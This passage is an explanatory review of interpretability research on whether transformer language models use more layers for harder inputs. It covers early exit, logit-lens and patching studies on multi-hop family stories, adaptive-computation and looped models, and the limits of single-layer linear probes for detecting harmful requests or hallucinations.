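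The skipped layers may still matter for later tokens. When a token exits at layer 12, later tokens that run past that layer have no states to attend to at its position. Shen and Zou compare several ways to handle the missing states. The model can compute them on demand, or copy the state from the exit layer, as CALM does. It can also hide the token from attention in the layers it skipped, or require each token to exit no later than the one before. In their tests on Llama 3.2 1B, hiding tokens forced the model to run more layers to keep its accuracy.

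CALM's results suggest that later tokens often need little new information from the skipped layers, at least in T5's decoder. Summaries were almost as good when each skipped layer received a copied state and applied its own weights to it. When Schuster and colleagues instead copied the output of the exit layer's attention weights, the oracle's ROUGE-L score fell from 38.24 to 23.02. The later tokens mostly needed the old information, transformed by each layer's own weights. This agrees with the small effect Csordás and colleagues found when skipping late layers at earlier tokens.

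Shen and Zou's method makes Llama models 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast by running compressed copies of the skipped layers, with weights stored in four bits. Each token still passes through a version of every layer, so the speed-up doesn't show that any of them were unnecessary.

### Separating readable from computed

Deng took a step towards testing this on individual inputs by weakening the updates from the last 15% of layers. In a 7B Qwen model, removing those updates completely lowered accuracy on the negation prompts only from 98% to 95%. But it changed the answer on 11% of pairs in the third where the model most strongly preferred the wrong answer midway through the layers, and on none in the third where that preference was weakest. On a second set of prompts, about who did what to whom, the figures were 29% and 3%. Readouts from the intact model therefore helped predict which inputs depended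 on the late layers.

Storing the model's weights less precisely did not affect these pairs more than the others, so they weren't simply easier to disrupt. But removing half the feed-forward channels in the middle layers did affect them more, so they did not depend only on the late layers. It is also unclear whether the late layers retrieved the right answer or strengthened one that was already there.

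A cleaner experiment would use facts stored in known layers. Researchers could invent a few thousand names, pair each with a random word, and teach the pairs to a 32-layer model by training only layers 18 to 20. No layer below 18 could then link a name to its word. If a lens returned the right word at layer 12 more often than chance, the lens itself must have learned the link. In a second copy of the model, they would train only layers 5 to 7. The number of layers between these and the lens's first correct readout would show how far the lens lags behind the computation.

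They could then apply the most accurate lens to ordinary facts and combine it with an intervention. Starting above the layers that put together the Colosseum's name, they would replace the updates from a few neighbouring layers with those from a matching prompt about the Louvre, and let the remaining layers run normally. They would repeat this at higher layers to find where the replacement does most to change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The readout depth might be layer 9 for one Colosseum prompt and layer 18 for another. If the layers with the most effect were also higher for the second prompt, the lookup itself would have moved. If those layers were the same for both prompts, only the point at which the lens could read the answer would have changed.

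## Do longer chains of reasoning use more layers?

If hard inputs need more layers than easy ones, a ten-step chain of reasoning should use more layers than a two-step chain. Neither Csordás and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues found any sign of this. Curth and colleagues did find some evidence of it in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, using a task that let them add one step at a time.

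### Family stories with two to ten hops

The task comes from CLUTRR, a program that generates family trees and describes part of one, with one relation per sentence. One two-hop prompt is "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth. Therefore ...", which the model should continue with "daughter". Each further hop adds a person. A five-hop story leads from Kenneth to his wife Stella, her son Gregory, Gregory's son Jim, Jim's brother Adrian and Adrian's brother Juan, who is Kenneth's grandson.

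Each of the 14 possible answers, from "mother" to "niece", is a single token, so the model has to finish the chain in one pass through its layers. Curth and colleagues generated 100 test stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops and gave them to GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last position and recorded whether the top token was correct, along with the total probability of the 14 family words.

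They also used activation patching to follow a single relation through the model. They changed one relation in a story, ran the changed story, and restored the original state at one layer and one position. Let D be the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of its new answer. The recovery score is

R = max(0, (D₍patched₎ − D₍changed₎) / (D₍original₎ − D₍changed₎))

For example, suppose the change turns the answer from "brother" to "uncle" and lowers D from 4 to −2. If restoring one state raises D to 1, it recovers 3 of the 6 points lost, so the score is 0.5.

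Restoring the state at the changed word works in early layers but stops working once other positions have picked up the changed relation. Restoring it at the last position works only after information about the relation has arrived there. The two curves show roughly when the information leaves the changed word and when it reaches the last position, where the model answers. Each setting used about 30 stories in which the change altered the model's top prediction, whether or not either prediction was right.

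### Results in pretrained models

In every model, the logit lens gave family words a very high probability from about two thirds of the way through the layers. This happened earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. In almost all the models, the probability dipped again in the last few layers.

In most of the smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for stories of every length. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it started to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This is the study's best evidence for the second view, but a curve that ends lower can easily appear to start later. Suppose accuracy climbs steadily from zero between layers 20 and 30, reaching 80% on two-hop stories and 20% on ten-hop stories. It passes 10% just after layer 21 on the short stories and at layer 25 on the long ones, even though both climbs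 began at layer 20.

The total probability of the family words also rose at later layers for long stories in these models. Predicting a family word after "Elizabeth is Michael's" doesn't require working out the chain, so part of the delay may be unrelated to the number of hops. Stories with more hops are also longer texts, and these experiments don't separate the effect of hops from the effect of text length.

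Phi-4-Reasoning got up to 50% of the ten-hop stories right at intermediate layers, but only 10% at the last layer. Its final top token was often a row of underscores, like a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect this is partly because the model's later training taught it to expect a chat format, which they didn't use. If so, the late layers were changing the format of the reply, and the low final score is a poor measure of how many hops the model can handle.

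In the patching results, however, information left the changed word at an earlier layer in longer stories, especially when the word was in the middle of the story. It also reached the last position earlier on average, whereas the second view leads us to expect longer chains to finish later. The pretrained GPT-2 Large was an exception, because information reached the last position later in longer stories.

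These stories contained only brothers and sisters until the researchers changed one relation, usually to "father" or "mother". When they repeated the experiment with a mix of relations, information again left the changed word at an earlier layer in longer stories, but it no longer arrived at an earlier layer. They conclude that models use more layers to combine information across positions when chains are longer. The mixed stories support this better than the sibling stories, where departure and arrival both moved earlier, so the model may have used the same number of layers but started sooner.

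The sibling stories are also a weak test of reasoning. A brother's brother's brother is still a brother, so adding hops barely changes the problem, and a model could reach "uncle" by detecting the one "father" among the siblings. Each hop also adds words after the changed one. More positions can then pick up the changed relation, so restoring a single state may fail at an earlier layer even if each layer does what it did before. The patching is good evidence that the layer at which information moves depends on the input, but much weaker evidence that the number of reasoning steps is the cause.

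### What training changes

Curth and colleagues then finetuned the GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. Full finetuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA freezes them and trains small additions, here only to the attention weights. In both cases, the training rewarded only the answer word, and the researchers replaced names with labels such as "Person3" so that the models couldn't memorise the family trees.

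With both LoRA and full finetuning, the models learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on. The LoRA models also solved stories of 11 to 15 hops, while the fully finetuned ones got worse on them. Full finetuning also destroyed the models' general language ability. On Wikipedia text, the perplexity of GPT-2 XL (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 14.2 to 14.5 with LoRA and to over 1,000 with full finetuning. But LoRA also raised the smallest Pythia model's perplexity above 1,000.

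The fully finetuned models came closest to the second view. Their answers became readable at later layers for longer stories, especially in the larger models. In the LoRA models, answers became readable at about the same depth for every story length, much as before finetuning. But in patching experiments, both kinds of model started mixing information earlier and finished later when the chain was longer. So the lens and patching results disagree for the LoRA models.

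The fully finetuned models also mixed relations from the first layers on, whereas the LoRA models still used those layers mainly to join tokens into words. Curth and colleagues suggest that full finetuning fails on longer stories because the model already uses all its layers for stories of the lengths it was trained on. That is possible, but a model with a perplexity over 1,000 may simply have overfitted.

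The success of LoRA on longer stories may not carry over to other tasks. CLUTRR's family trees have only three generations, so very long stories must contain a larger share of sibling relations, which are easy to resolve. *Composition Collapse* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chains of facts. Training on two-step and four-step chains raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on six-step chains, but by only 7 on eight-step chains.

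A model can learn to use more depth without losing its general ability. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) gave models short programs such as "A = apple, B = A, C = B" and asked for the value of the last variable. Thirteen pretrained models could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. They then trained a small LoRA at the input to layer 14 of Qwen3-8B, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary text. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 10.14 to 10.148.

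They also trained a linear readout to identify the starting value each line led back to, in programs with 16-line chains. In the original model, the readout worked only up to line 4, which it reached at layer 17. With the LoRA, it reached line 5 after layer 16, line 9 after layer 20 and line 16 after layer 22. Patching showed the same progression. Longer chains therefore used later layers, but not at a fixed rate of one layer per step, since the last seven lines took only two layers.

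This suggests one reason for the flat results in pretrained models. A model that stops working through a chain after three lines would not need more layers when the chain has ten. A study of problems too long for the model would then find the same depth at every difficulty, and researchers could mistake the model's failure to finish the chain for a fixed schedule of computation.

Models trained from scratch on chains of facts do learn to use later layers for each successive hop. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2-style model on invented people and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" For four-hop questions, they replaced the model's hidden states at the last position with states from questions that differed in one intermediate person. The first person in the chain mattered most at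 layer 1, the second at layers 2 and 3, and the rest at later layers.

Learning this took a lot of data. On the larger of two datasets, the model needed 100 times as many questions for four hops as for two, or five times as many if it practised shorter chains first. Ordinary text may contain too few such questions for pretrained models to learn the same thing. Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers L must satisfy

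L ≥ k / (8pdH)

for some sets of facts, where k is the number of hops, p the bits of numerical precision, d the width of the model and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question. The bound grows in proportion to k, but it is extremely loose. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768 and 12 heads, at 16-bit precision, it requires more than one layer only when the chain exceeds a million hops. The patching is much better evidence that real models need the extra depth.

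### Conflicting answers or different questions?

Curth and colleagues think the earlier studies missed the effect because they averaged over many tokens, defined difficulty loosely and used measures that are hard to interpret. Each of these problems explains part of the disagreement.

Averages like those of Hu and colleagues can hide a shift in a few important tokens, but measuring a single-token answer does not always reveal one either. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions that ranged from everyday common sense to graduate-level science. They used the logit lens to find the layer where the model's eventual choice made its biggest jump in the ranking of the four letters. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, this was layer 25 on all four datasets.

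In their figures for Qwen3-4B, the eventual choice had an average rank of 2.2 to 2.5 just before layer 25, close to the 2.5 expected by chance. At layer 25, the average was between 1.01 and 1.09, so the choice must have ranked first on at least 91% of the questions in each dataset. Almost every answer was therefore readable by layer 25, whether the question was easy or hard. Llama-3.1-8B was less uniform. Its biggest jump came at layer 18 on three datasets, but on one of these the average rank after the jump was still 1.97, so the choice must still have ranked below first on at least 32% of the questions.

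Even in Qwen3-4B, layer 25 may only be converting an answer into a letter. The model could have worked out at layer 15 that the second option was right on one question, and at layer 22 on another, and the lens could still first show "B" at layer 25 both times.

Difficulty labels can also be misleading. The levels in MATH reflect how hard a problem is for people, which may differ from how hard it is for a model. In most of the models tested in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026), harder datasets had a larger share of solvable problems that the model could solve only by skipping or repeating some layers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was an exception, apparently because the labels didn't match what was hard for that model. But Csordás and colleagues also found a flat depth score on MQuAKE, where they knew the number of hops, so loose labels can't be the whole explanation.

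The choice of measure probably matters most. Curth and colleagues applied two measures from the earlier studies to their own stories: the size of each layer's update, and whether it points along the residual stream or against it. In the pretrained models, neither measure changed much or consistently with the number of hops, even though the lens and patching found differences on the same task. In the finetuned models, longer chains clearly affected the direction of the updates.

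Lu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *HyperLens*, show how much can depend on the readout. With the logit lens, they could hardly tell easy coding tasks from hard ones in Qwen2.5-7B. They then passed each intermediate state through the model's last five layers before decoding it, and the two separated clearly. They summarise the difference as

Ω = Σₖ (1 − Cₖ)

where Cₖ is the average confidence when decoding from layer *k*, and the sum covers the later layers, where confidence rises steadily. Ω was 1.78 for the easy tasks and 3.05 for the hard ones. They found the same tendency across eight models and eight datasets, and call Ω a measure of cognitive effort. However, Ω also goes up if a model is less confident at every layer, even when its confidence starts to rise at the same point. It shows that hard tasks leave the model less certain, but not that any computation has moved.

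Most of the disagreement therefore arises because the results measure different things. The depth score counts only effects on later tokens. In a CLUTRR story the answer comes last, so the score would miss any work done at the final position. The same model can therefore have a flat depth score and still reach its answer in a late layer.

For most of the models tested, the patching results contradict the general claim that depth doesn't change with the complexity of the input, whatever the cause of the shift. The studies also seem to disagree about whether later steps use later layers. When Csordás and colleagues erased tokens from an arithmetic prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens stopped mattering at about the same depth, but in the family stories, most pretrained models incorporated the last relation last. Both methods measure how deep into the model the information at a given position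 still matters, but the studies used different tasks and few examples. The order of the relations in a story may also matter for reasons that don't apply to arithmetic.

In a single run, some steps can happen at a fixed layer while the layer of others can vary. Jin and colleagues patched the original Qwen3-8B and found that the starting value, such as "apple", stayed at its own position until about layer 32 of 36, whether the chain had one line or four. Information about the links between variables reached the final position earlier, beginning with the link nearest the question. Tracking only the starting value would therefore suggest a fixed schedule, even though the steps involving the links are spread over several layers.

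### A test that could settle the matter

Nobody seems to have repeated the CLUTRR experiments yet. A repeat could separate the number of hops from the length of the text by adding irrelevant relations to the shorter stories until all the stories are equally long. Every relation in the chain should change the answer, which rules out strings of siblings. All the stories should end with the same step, such as going from a man's sister to her son, who is the man's nephew. The researchers would keep only stories for which the model gives the correct answer with similar confidence.

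The researchers would then have to find the layers that perform this last step. They could use the measure in *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers repeatedly. The measure is the first depth at which an ordinary probe's accuracy exceeds that of a probe trained on shuffled labels by at least 0.5. This comparison guards against probes that succeed without finding real information in the state, but it gives only one depth for a whole group of stories. To get a depth for each story, the researchers would also patch the updates of individual layers, using a matching story in which the sister has a daughter.

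If the model turned "sister" into "nephew" in later layers each time the story gained a hop before that step, longer reasoning would push computation deeper. If the layers stayed the same, the fixed schedule would hold for this step, even if the model used more of the layers below it. If the layers differed between stories with the same number of hops, something other than difficulty could move a step, as the third view claims. Computing the depth score for the same stories, with a few more words after the answer to provide later tokens, would show whether the score can detect such a shift.

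## Models built to vary their own depth

An ordinary transformer runs all its layers on every token, so researchers have to infer how much depth an input needs. Some networks learn how many layers to run on each token, or how many times to repeat the same layers, so researchers can count these steps directly. If hard inputs need more computation, they should get more steps, unless something else in training determines the count.

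### Learning when to stop

Many of these designs borrow from adaptive computation time, which Graves (2016) introduced in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state. Adaptive computation time lets the network update that state several times before it moves on to the next item.

After each step *n*, a small halting unit reads the state and returns a number hₙ between 0 and 1. The network stops at step N, the first at which these numbers add up to almost 1:

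N = min { n : h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≥ 1 − ε }

Graves set ε to 0.01, which allows the network to stop after one step. The output is a weighted average of the steps' outputs. Each step's weight is its halting value, except that the last step gets the remainder, R = 1 − (h₁ + … + h₍N−1₎), so the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the halting values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.3, so the network stops at step 3, and the remainder is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the three steps give the right answer probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the final probability is

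0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.59

The early steps still count towards the output, so the halting step is not simply the point at which the answer was ready.

Without a penalty on steps, the network would take as many as it could, because more steps reduce its errors. Graves therefore added a penalty of τ(N + R), or 3.3τ in this example, to the training loss. The number of steps depended heavily on τ, and Graves found no obvious way to choose τ. A step count therefore reflects the size of the penalty as well as the difficulty of the input.

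In one test, the network received 64 numbers and had to judge whether the number of ones was odd. Without adaptive computation time it was wrong almost 40% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With the time penalty τ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5%. But when τ was low, networks that differed only in their random starting weights took very different numbers of steps on the same task. On Wikipedia text, which the network predicted one character at a time, it took more steps where the next character was hard to predict, such as at the spaces between words, but the extra steps did little to improve its predictions.

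Graves also describes networks trained with the expected number of steps as the penalty. They learned to put nearly all the probability on the first step, which kept the penalty low, but then continued for many more steps and made the last state so large that it dominated the average.

### Repeating one set of weights

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) brought this method to transformers. A Universal Transformer applies one block of weights repeatedly. Each position has its own halting values, and once a position halts, the model copies that position's state forward so that other positions can still attend to it.

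"Universal Transformers" tested its model on bAbI, a set of short stories with questions that require one, two or three facts from the story. The average number of steps per position was 2.3 for one fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. The three-fact stories are longer and contain more irrelevant facts, and many positions in them halted after one or two steps. The average still rose because a few positions ran for much longer. This is what the second view predicts, although the averages come from different tasks.

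However, variable depth contributed little to the model's accuracy. In the setting with the most training data and a separate model for each task, the model's error was 0.21% with halting and 0.23% with a fixed number of steps, compared with 15.2% for an ordinary transformer. Most of the improvement must have come from the rest of the design, probably the reuse of weights.

In *How Many Layers and Why?*, Simoulin and Crabbé (2021) added Graves's mechanism to ALBERT, a relative of BERT whose layers all share the same weights. They trained the model to fill in masked words and to judge whether two passages were in their original order. The largest version could repeat its layer up to 24 times. On average, it repeated the layer 16.0 times for masked words, 9.2 times for unmasked words, and 22.5 times for a marker at the start of the input.

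That marker is always the same and needs no guessing, but the model uses its state to judge the order of the passages. Simoulin and Crabbé conclude that extra repeats go to tokens that are either difficult or crucial to the task. They then fine-tuned the model separately on four grammatical tasks and counted the repeats on one collection of sentences:

| Type of word | Tense of main verb | Number of subject | Number of object | Sentence structure |
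|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Direct object | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Main verb | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Average | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

Direct objects received about one more repeat when the model had to tell whether the object was singular or plural than when it had to do so for the subject. The words were the same in both tasks, so their own difficulty can't explain the change. Some of the change is a general increase, since subjects also received many repeats on the object task. Still, the depth a token gets depends partly on its role in the task, which doesn't fit well with the simple version of the second view.

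### Quotas and skipped layers

A model can also vary its depth by letting tokens skip layers. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, gave each participating layer a router, which multiplies a token's state **x** by a learned vector to get a score *r*. The layer processes only the *k* tokens with the highest scores:

- a selected token's state becomes **x** + *r*·f(**x**), where f is the layer's usual computation
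- any other token's state stays as **x**

A token can skip layer 14 and rejoin at layer 15, which early exit doesn't allow. In the best version, every other layer had a router that chose 256 of the 2,048 tokens (12.5%) to process, and the rest skipped that layer. One such model slightly outperformed the best ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation, and ran about 60% faster per training step. Choosing the tokens at random worked far worse, so the routers had learned to make useful choices.

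The quota makes the step counts hard to interpret. A layer processes 256 tokens however difficult the text is, so the total can't rise with difficulty. A token may also skip a layer only because others in the same text scored higher. In a preliminary analysis, Raposo and colleagues found that tokens processed by more layers tended to have less certain predictions, which is consistent with harder tokens getting more layers. But they point out that later tokens can't attend to a token at a layer it skipped. The router may therefore select an easy token because the rest of the text depends on it.

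Lawson and Aitchison (2025), in *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, removed the quota. They drew on evidence from Lad and colleagues, among others, that the middle layers are the most redundant. In the first half of their model, each layer adds a non-negative number to a running total for each token. Once the total reaches 1, the token skips a block of layers centred on the middle. In a 12-layer model with layers numbered from 0, a token whose total reaches 1 at layer 4 skips layers 4 to 7 and resumes at layer 8. Other tokens can't attend to it in the layers it skips.

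Lawson and Aitchison compared their layer-skipping model with ordinary models of 2 to 12 layers, which process every token in full. It predicted no better than a shallower ordinary model with the same estimated computation. The estimate favored the layer-skipping model, because it assumed that skipping a layer saved all of that layer's computation. Lawson and Aitchison trained on about 10 billion tokens, a small amount by current standards, so the result may not hold at larger scales.

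### Counting loops in language models

Recent looped language models repeat a whole stack of layers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run their stack up to four times. After loop *t*, an exit gate gives a probability λₜ of stopping there, provided the token has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at loop *t* is

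p(t) = λₜ (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ₍t−1₎)

and the fourth loop takes whatever probability is left. The token exits once the total passes a threshold. If the first three gates give 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.36, 0.27 and 0.27, and the running totals are 0.10, 0.46, 0.73 and 1. With a threshold of 0.3 the token exits after the second loop, and with 0.5 after the third.

Zhu and colleagues write that this training allocates steps according to the difficulty of the input. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, found little variation in the number of loops. Depending on the threshold, most tokens exited after the second or third loop, and almost none after the first. Most also exited at the same loop as the token before them. With a threshold of 0.3, the versions trained for long reasoning stopped after the second loop for nearly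 all prompt tokens and about 80% of generated ones.

They attribute this to a term that Zhu and colleagues had added to the training loss to stop the gates from always choosing the last loop. It rewards each token for spreading its exit probability over all four loops, so every token ends up with a similar spread. Mishra and colleagues instead rewarded spread in the average over a batch of tokens. With two tokens and two loops, the original term gives its highest reward only when each token has a 50–50 split, whereas the new one also gives it when one token always exits after the first loop and the other always after the second.

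Small models trained this way, with 160 million parameters, exited at varied depths, and in a few samples the early exits were mostly easy tokens such as commas and spaces. However, the new term penalises a model if all its tokens exit at the same loop, so some variation would appear even if every token needed the same depth. A few samples are also weak evidence that the extra loops go to the tokens that need them.

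The full-size models provide better evidence that extra loops help some tokens. Averaged over six benchmarks in maths, science and coding, the 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 48.9% of problems when every token ran two loops. It solved 58.5% when the gate could send tokens through more loops, although tokens averaged only 2.3 loops. Giving the same number of extra loops to tokens chosen at random would show how much of that gain depends on the gate's choices.

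### Reading the states between loops

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can repeat its central block any number of times. If Huginn reasons step by step as it loops, intermediate results should become readable before final ones. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the model should reach 6 before 7.

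Huginn has two opening layers, four layers that repeat and two closing layers. Lu and colleagues ran 16 repeats and decoded the state after every layer with both the logit lens and a "coda lens", which first passes the state through the closing layers. After each of the first three repeating layers, the logit lens mostly returned numbers, but after the fourth it returned words like "friendships" and "impulse". The coda lens returned digits from the same fourth-layer states and words like "answer" after the first layer. This pattern recurred in every repeat, so a researcher who used only the logit lens would see the numbers vanish and return 16 times.

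Lu and colleagues then used each lens only at the layer where it worked best. On 67 sums that the model got right, the intermediate and final results both rose quickly through the rankings in the first few loops, with the final result ranked higher from the start. In most examples the two swapped places around the sixth loop, possibly because the model was rechecking its answer. This gives little support to the idea that each loop performs one reasoning step, but neither lens can rule it out. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) decodes looped transformers after every pass and, unlike Lu and colleagues' study, intervenes on the states to test whether the model uses what the lens finds.

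### What becomes of "layer 15"

A looped model runs the same layers more than once, so a layer number doesn't identify a single point in the computation. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls each run of a layer a virtual layer. The smaller Ouro model has 24 layers and four loops, so it has 96 virtual layers, and layer 15 runs as virtual layers 15, 39, 63 and 87. Each of these runs uses the same weights but may act on different states.

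Relative depth also becomes ambiguous. On its first run, layer 15 is 63% of the way through the stack, but 16% of the way through all four loops, or 31% of the way through for a token that exits after two. A token that exits after two loops never reaches virtual layer 63, so a probe there has no state to read. The caching method of Mishra and colleagues lets later tokens attend to the exited token's last available state instead, much as CALM does in early exit.

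Whether one probe could work on layer 15 in every loop depends on how much that layer's state changes from loop to loop. Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 loops. In three of them, including Huginn, each layer's state soon settled near its own fixed point, so the model repeated the same cycle of states. A probe trained on layer 15 in one late loop should therefore work in the next. The states of the fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting, but it was trained for only four loops.

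Even within Ouro's normal range, readout depth is hard to interpret. In the later loops, the logit lens's accuracy on multiple-choice questions falls in the early layers and rises again towards the end. Blayney and colleagues think the early layers convert the state back from a form suited to predicting the next token. An answer could therefore be readable at the end of the second loop, unreadable early in the third and readable again later, without the model having lost it.

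If a token skips layer 15 in a Mixture-of-Depths model, its state after that layer is the same as its state after layer 14. For that token, a probe at layer 15 would detect only what earlier layers computed. Removing layer 15 could affect the token only through other tokens that used the layer.

Looping also removes the main obstacle to the third view. If a looped model stores the link from the Colosseum to Rome in layer 9 but identifies the arena in *Gladiator* only at layer 12, it can still use that link when layer 9 runs again in the next loop, as virtual layer 33. Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models store about the same amount of knowledge per parameter, roughly two bits, but that looped models are much better at tasks that combine facts. This is the expected result if looped models can use the same stored fact at several depths.

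### How much carries over to ordinary models

Ordinary models have no halting mechanism, and their training doesn't penalize them for using more layers. Graves, Zhu and colleagues, and Lawson and Aitchison all report that without some pressure to use fewer steps, their networks tend to use all the depth available. An ordinary model may therefore spread even an easy computation over many layers. The step counts in this section show what a network can learn when its training encourages it to save or vary steps, but they are poor evidence of how an ordinary model distributes its work.

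To find out whether architecture or training causes the fixed depth they saw in pretrained models, Csordás and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and MoEUT, a Universal Transformer with 244 million parameters, from scratch on arithmetic. Some models learned to predict both the question and the answer, and others only the answer. The ordinary transformer used little of the second half of its layers when it also had to predict the questions, which are mostly unpredictable, but used more layers when it predicted only the answers. MoEUT used more of its layers in both cases, and its depth seemed to vary more with the input.

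Both the architecture and the training objective may matter. But the depth analysis rests on residual erasure in four examples, which Csordás and colleagues inspected by eye, and all the models got one of the four wrong. Using more layers also did not guarantee better results. On problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 36% and the ordinary transformer 41% when both were trained on the questions as well as the answers. When they were trained only on the answers, MoEUT scored 63% and the ordinary transformer 48%. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on answers alone did not reproduce the effect, so a change of objective may come too late once a model has learned how to use its layers.

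The order of the stages seems to carry over better than the step counts. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer's attention spreads over earlier tokens. Within each loop, Ouro's attention followed much the same pattern that ordinary Llama models show over their full depth, even though Ouro was trained to loop from the start. Huginn's pattern did not match that of any ordinary model they knew of. Ouro, at least, combines a fixed order of stages with an adjustable number of loops, so evidence for one doesn't count against the other.

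## What a probe at one layer misses

Suppose a model retrieves the Colosseum's location on some prompt, but a probe at layer 15 doesn't detect it. This can happen in three ways. The model may write the location into the residual stream only after layer 15. It may write the location earlier but erase it before layer 15. Or the state at layer 15 may contain the location in a different direction from the one the probe learned.

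A probe at a higher layer can find the location if the model writes it after layer 15, and a probe at a lower layer can find it if the model erases it before then. Probing another layer may not help if the model represents the location along a different direction for some inputs. For example, a linear probe with weights (1, 0) gives the state (3, 0) a score of 3 and the state (0, 3) a score of 0, although a different probe at the same layer could read both. One way to check for this is to train a second probe at layer 15 to tell the missed inputs from negative ones.

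The direction a probe finds can change for reasons unrelated to depth. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in answers that the model read but had not written. The directions that separated true answers from hallucinated ones in different datasets were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction. In a pilot with 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written itself, the direction from the pre-written answers did no better than chance. When such a probe fails, the change in the kind of text is a more likely cause than the choice of layer.

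### A feature that appears at layer 12 or layer 20

A probe at one layer can miss a feature just because the feature appears at different layers on different inputs. Suppose a 32-layer model marks harmful requests with a single feature, which appears at layer 12 on 60% of these requests and at layer 20 on the other 40%. A probe at layer 15 can detect at most 60% of them. A probe at layer 22 can detect them all if the feature persists. But if the model erases the feature by layer 18 on a quarter of the requests where it appeared at layer 12, the probe at layer 22 can detect at most 45% + 40% = 85%, and no probe at a single layer can detect them all.

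The developer could instead put a probe at each of the 11 layers from 12 to 22 and raise an alarm if any of them fires. This would find every harmful request, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each probe fires on 1% of harmless requests and the probes err independently, the share of harmless requests that set off at least one is

1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.105

or about 10.5%. To bring this back down to 1%, each probe could fire on only about 0.09% of harmless requests, and such a strict threshold would probably miss more of the harmful ones. In a real model, neighbouring layers have similar states, so their probes would make many of the same mistakes and the total would be lower than 10.5%.

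Averaging the 11 scores avoids the extra false alarms but lowers the score when the feature appears late. Suppose each probe returns 1 if it detects the feature and 0 otherwise. When the feature appears at layer 20, only the probes at layers 20, 21 and 22 return 1, so the average is 3/11, or 0.27. A threshold of 0.5 would still miss all of these requests.

### The belief layer and the most accurate layer

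In practice, researchers rarely know when a feature appears on each input. They can look for the layer where the average probe score rises fastest, sometimes described as the belief layer. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, call it the belief point and define it as the layer *l* that maximises

S̄(*l*) − S̄(*l* − 1)

where S̄(*l*) is the mean score of the positive examples at layer *l*. In the example above, without any erasure, the mean score rises by 0.6 at layer 12 and by 0.4 at layer 20. The belief layer is therefore 12, where a probe misses two harmful requests in five. The most accurate layers are 20 and above.

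The belief layer can be misleading even as an average. Its definition uses only positive examples, so it counts a rise in the probe's score even when negative examples show the same rise. The score is the dot product of the probe's direction and the state, so it can rise just because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth.

For toxicity, Palit and colleagues found the belief layer at layer 22 in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and at nearly the same relative depth in Llama-3.2-1B, at layer 14 of 16. For truthfulness, the belief layer was 14 in Gemma and 1 in Llama, so its relative depth in one model would not have predicted its depth in the other. However, the truthfulness score in Llama was very low, so its steepest rise may not mean much.

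The score can also fall and recover. In Gemma-2-2B, the score of a probe for multi-hop questions fell below its starting value at layer 6 and recovered at layer 15. Palit and colleagues suggest that the model first has to combine several facts, which temporarily makes the state look more like simple recall. A probe trained at layer 10 might still work, since it only needs to score multi-hop questions higher than single-hop ones. But a developer who reused a threshold from another layer could miss many multi-hop questions.

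A probe may be most accurate at a layer that only carries forward what an earlier layer computed. Later layers can also make a feature easier to read by strengthening it or removing information that interferes with it.

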